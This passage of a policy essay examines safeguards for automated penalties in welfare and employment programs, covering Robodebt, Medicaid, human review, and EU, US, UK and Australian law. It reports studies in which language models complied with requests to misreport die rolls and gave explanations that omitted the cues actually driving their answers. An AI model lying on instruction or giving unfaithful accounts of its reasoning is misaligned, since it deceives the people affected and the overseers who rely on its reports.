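Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances", and the ban worked best at the end of the participant's own instructions. A government that relies on such bans has to foresee each specific abuse. The people running Australia's compliance system didn't know that their cancellations were unlawful, so they couldn't have forbidden the practice.

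These models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's may refuse more often. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so newer models are not necessarily less obedient. The task also involved only lying about a die roll for a few cents, and both people and models might refuse to do something as harmful as taking away a family's income. Comparing people with models is still informative because both received the same requests.

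### Officials who refuse

A government that wants to misuse penalties needs officials to carry them out, and some may refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order, but the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

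Refusal is most powerful when an order takes many people to carry out. If 100 officials each have a 5% chance of publicly refusing an unlawful order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99%. If copies of a single model do the work instead and all behave alike, that chance is only 5%. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) worry about "AI henchmen" for this reason and argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders.

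One objection is that officials usually comply. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. The calculation above also overstates how readily officials would refuse, because they watch what their colleagues do and need their salaries. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer working on Robodebt, warned senior managers about the scheme in 2017, but it ran for more than two years after that. Nobody asked again the question that would have stopped Australia's unlawful cancellations, even though asking it took no courage.

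Refusal can also be an abuse of power. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Similarly, a welfare official who dislikes a new exemption can quietly withhold it from many more people.

A well-designed agent could do better than officials on both counts. It has no pension to lose, and if it were trained to refuse unlawful orders, it would refuse them in every office at once. It might also catch mistakes that people miss, for example by checking the software's instructions against the law every morning. Such checks would have helped the 964 Australian job seekers more than a courageous official would have.

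An AI agent's refusal may not stop an order. The manager can reword the request or switch to another company's model, and people outside the office may never find out. By contrast, when Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned in 1973 rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor, the news was reported nationwide.

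## Which safeguards have evidence behind them, and what does the law require?

A government can't count on an AI agent to refuse a bad order, so people facing penalties need protections that don't depend on the agent's judgment. Most of the evidence on these protections involves officials and fixed-rule software, but for human review, researchers have also tested how well people check advice from AI.

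### Notice and written reasons

Notice gives people time to explain before they lose money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended giving Australian job seekers in the Penalty Zone the same five business days to respond as everyone else. Of the reported failures that officials rejected there, 9% were rejected because of bereavement, childcare or caring for a sick relative. Five more days of payment cost about A$360 at the lowest rate, and much of that would later go out as back pay anyway.

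Written reasons help people decide whether to challenge a penalty. Services Australia's template letter for cancellations gave only one reason, that the person had no reasonable excuse, and put the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded interviews that the Ombudsman's staff watched, the officer never mentioned that right. Officers already had to record their reasons, so including them in the letter would take little extra work.

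Good evidence shows that clearer messages change what people do. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah, 2020) studied people summoned to court in New York City for minor offenses. A redesigned summons form reduced missed court dates by 13%, and text reminders reduced them by 21%. The study didn't test whether better letters help people overturn wrongful penalties, but people who don't understand a letter about a penalty are unlikely to challenge the penalty.

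An AI agent could write a detailed letter in seconds, but the reasons it gives might not be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues influenced models' answers with irrelevant cues, such as example questions where the right answer was always "A". The models almost never mentioned the cue in their explanations. An agent's letter should therefore identify the rule and the evidence, which a person can check, rather than only describe the agent's reasoning.

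### Can a person check the machine?

Governments often promise that a human will review automated decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this promise. Green argued that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to the software, and when they overrule it, they often make the outcome worse. The promise of review can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame to front-line staff. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

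Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice.
- Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they sided with it up to 90% of the time.
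- Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors advice from a language model. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all had been trained to use AI.
- Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people trick questions and an AI assistant. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers did not eliminate the problem.

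None of these experiments involved benefit penalties, and participants had little information beyond the file and the advice. Polish job centers had a similar problem. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Such a low rate suggests that clerks rarely reconsidered the result, though they may have been right to agree with it in some cases.

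Reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when overruling a score required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include.

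The Australian reviews also changed outcomes when officials learned something new by talking to job seekers. But officials need time for that conversation, and someone who has to clear 200 flags in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Officials also need authority over the penalty, which they lacked in Australia's unlawful cancellations.

The order of the steps may also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice, though they disliked the designs that worked best. An official could hear Leah's account and write down a provisional decision before opening the agent's recommendation.

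An agency can test its reviewers directly. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A benefit agency could add cases with known errors to the review queue and publish the share that officials catch. If they catch few, the agency shouldn't count the review as a safeguard.

### Automatic approvals, human refusals

An agency can let software approve people but require a human to decide before anyone loses a payment, as with the approval tools suggested for Medicaid's work requirement. German administrative law allows fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and the official would have no discretion.

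American Medicaid shows how this protection can fail. In 2023, states were rechecking everyone's eligibility after the pandemic and had to renew people automatically if existing data showed they still qualified. Systems in about 30 states wrongly checked whole households instead of individuals. A child who still qualified could lose coverage if a parent no longer did and the family didn't return a form. The federal government told the affected states to pause such removals, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, regained coverage.

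The software was meant to help people stay insured, but when it couldn't approve someone, the next steps were a form and then removal from coverage. The safeguard works only if failed matches go to a person who can look into them. The safeguard also costs money, because some people who no longer qualify keep their benefits for longer.

### Paying people while they appeal

A successful appeal comes too late for someone who has already been evicted. Under US Medicaid rules, people generally keep their coverage if they ask for a hearing before a cut takes effect, although the state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

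Suppose 100 people appeal against the loss of $150 a week, each appeal takes six weeks, and 40 people win. Continuing the payments during the appeals would give $54,000 to the 60 people who lose. Stopping the payments would leave each of the 40 winners $900 short while they waited. If the agency decided appeals in two weeks, continued payments to the losers would cost only $18,000, so paying people during appeals also gives the agency a reason to work faster. But the threat of having to repay the money if they lose could discourage people with good cases from appealing.

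### Stopping, counting and repaying

A tested way to halt a system limits the number of people harmed after someone finds an error. Australia eventually stopped its unlawful cancellations, but the department had to maintain the pause manually. It didn't publish revised guidelines for providers until June 2025, almost a year later. A full halt has to cover letters and staff guidance as well as software. An agency could rehearse one with fictional accounts.

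The right fallback depends on the program. If a benefit system halts, payments should continue. If a curfew system halts, officers may need to phone people who pose a risk to a former partner. The main drawback is that some people escape a justified penalty.

Publishing error rates can reveal a fault before thousands of people have to appeal, but appeals alone are a poor measure of those rates because people who appeal differ from those who don't. In a 1976 US Supreme Court case about disability benefits, the parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of certain appealed decisions. An agency therefore also needs to review a random sample of penalties.

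In American food assistance, states already review random samples of refusals, suspensions and terminations, as well as cases where they paid, although only payment errors count toward the federal financial penalties. In Australia, the department couldn't tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged.

Automatic repayment spares people from having to prove a loss that the agency caused. After Robodebt, Australia began refunding unlawful debts in July 2020 without requiring people to prove that they had suffered. By contrast, the department reviewed the 964 cancellation cases one by one. Paying the 313 people who received no offer the average of A$1,445 each would have cost about A$450,000 more. That extra cost seems a modest price for ending the process quickly, even though some of them would have lost their payments anyway.

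### The law in December 2026

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on social scoring | AI scores that lead to unrelated or disproportionate harm | In force since February 2025 |
| EU high-risk rules | AI used for public benefits or law enforcement | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| EU data protection right | Important decisions made solely by automated means | In force, with changes under negotiation |
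| US due process | Loss of benefits to which people have a legal claim | In force, applied case by case |
| UK automated-decision rules | Important decisions with no meaningful human involvement | In force since February 5, 2026 |
| Australia's Digital Protections Framework | Technology in employment services | Draft, planned for 2027 |

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that score people over time on their social behavior or personal traits if the score leads to treatment out of proportion to the behavior, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, such as cutting someone's housing benefit because of traffic offenses. An agency can still use AI to score missed appointments and reduce the related benefit if the penalty is proportionate.

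The Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably would not have covered the system that unlawfully cancelled Australians' payments.

AI that helps decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public benefits counts as high-risk. So do some law enforcement systems, such as those that assess the risk of reoffending. Developers will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Agencies will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware that they may rely too heavily on the system, but the experiment with trained doctors suggests that awareness isn't enough.

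The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The December 2027 date also covers law enforcement, according to the law firm COBALT. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make older systems comply, so an agency that starts using a system just before the December 2027 deadline could run it for more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

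The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefits, because a government can pass such a law. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal sentences.

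Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened the right. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A risk score that benefit officials almost always follow could count as one too. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company had refused someone a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The court held that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the automated assessment had used their data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the competing interests.

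The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing right still applies.

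**United States.** In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had to offer people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. New York had to give them notice with reasons, let them speak and question witnesses against them, and provide an impartial decision-maker who explained the result.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court refused to require a hearing before the government ended a man's disability benefits. It reasoned that these benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need and that the decisions relied mainly on medical records. A dissenting justice noted that the man's family had lost their home and furniture. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the current process is to make a mistake that an extra safeguard would prevent, and what the safeguard would cost the government.

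Suppose an American state pays Leah $150 a week in welfare, and its software suspends the payment as soon as a contractor records a missed appointment. Her interest in keeping the payment is strong because she lives on the money, although the prospect of back pay weakens that interest a little. The risk of error is high if the state's record resembles Australia's, where 27% of reported failures were dropped after a conversation with the recipient. Her excuse depends on events at home that only she can describe, whereas Eldridge's case depended on medical reports.

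If a phone call costs $30, calling 1,000 people would cost the state $30,000. Paying each of them for another week would cost up to $150,000, but 270 of them would be entitled to the money anyway. A court would probably require notice and a chance to respond before the state suspended payments. It might not require a full hearing for a suspension of a few days, but under *Goldberg* the state would have to offer one before ending the payments permanently.

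A state may have to pay damages for violating these rights. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people wrongly accused of fraud by the MiDAS system could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement. Probationers have a separate right to a hearing before a court revokes their probation, under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973).

**United Kingdom.** The UK used to give people the same right as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead lets organizations fully automate important decisions in most cases, if the person affected can learn about the decision, respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect on February 5, 2026, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). Since June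 19, people have also had a new right to complain directly to an organization that misuses their data, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

These protections can come after the decision, so a claimant could lose a payment before speaking to anyone. The new rules would make it easier for software to decide on Universal Credit sanctions, although benefit law would still require a judgment about whether the claimant had a good reason.

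Australia's Parliament required a Digital Protections Framework in 2022, and the government consulted on an early version that year. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a new draft on August 31, 2026 and took comments until September 28. The draft covers fair procedure, human rights, bias, privacy, transparency and accessibility in all federal employment programs. It sets out principles instead of detailed rules, and the department would publish a monitoring register each year.

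DEWR says it is still considering the responses. A register published once a year would be too slow to limit a fault like the one behind the unlawful cancellations. Monthly error reports would be more useful, together with a rule that the department must stop penalties when the error rate passes a set limit.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials preparing new laws, requires explicit legal authority before a system makes an administrative decision under legislation. It also says the law must make a human, identified by job title, ultimately responsible for the decision. That makes it clear whom to blame, but the person may still be unable to check the system.

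In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across the federal government (*No more Robodebt*, The Medical Republic). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own rules, according to a news report shared by Kate Chaney MP (2026).

### What these laws miss

People who are denied rewards have little legal protection. The European right covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which probably excludes a $10 gift card. The American right to a hearing depends on having a legal claim to the benefit, and a patient in a temporary program may not have one. Light rules make sense for small rewards, but an agent that wrongly denied one patient dozens of them could do real harm without making a decision that either right covers.

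A government can also call a score advisory and leave the formal decision to a person. *SCHUFA* partly closes this gap in the EU, and the British rules depend on whether the human involvement was meaningful. American law is weaker here. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a company's secret risk score at sentencing, as long as they received warnings about its limits and didn't treat it as decisive. A written warning is unlikely to be enough, because people in experiments readily follow wrong advice.

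Private vendors make it harder to find out what went wrong. Australians lodged 11,652 complaints about employment services in two years, and 94% concerned providers. The department couldn't report the outcomes of complaints about providers, and it couldn't see complaints made directly to them. An agency that buys an AI agent could avoid this with a contract that requires the vendor to hand over decision records and let outsiders test the system.

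### Do safeguards slow help and cost too much?

In his *Goldberg* dissent, Justice Hugo Black predicted that the required hearings would hurt the people they were meant to protect, because governments unable to stop payments quickly would investigate applicants for longer before paying them at all. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues more broadly that lawyers add procedures without accounting for the resulting delay and lost capacity to help.

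The objection is strongest when a safeguard delays help. Requiring an official to approve every gift card, for example, would slow California's program and weaken the reward. The objection is much weaker when a safeguard only delays a penalty, because the person keeps getting paid in the meantime. Black's worry still applies if the extra cost leads a government to tighten the rules for applicants, so agencies should choose cheap safeguards first and save full hearings for serious losses.

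Skipping safeguards can also be expensive. Fixing Robodebt cost Australian taxpayers about A$2 billion, according to Santow and Sacher (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney. Much of that was probably money the government should never have collected, so the figure overstates what better safeguards would have saved. Calling every Australian job seeker before a suspension would cost roughly A$52 million a year by the earlier estimate, or about A$200 million over four years. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure about a tenth as expensive as Robodebt every four years.
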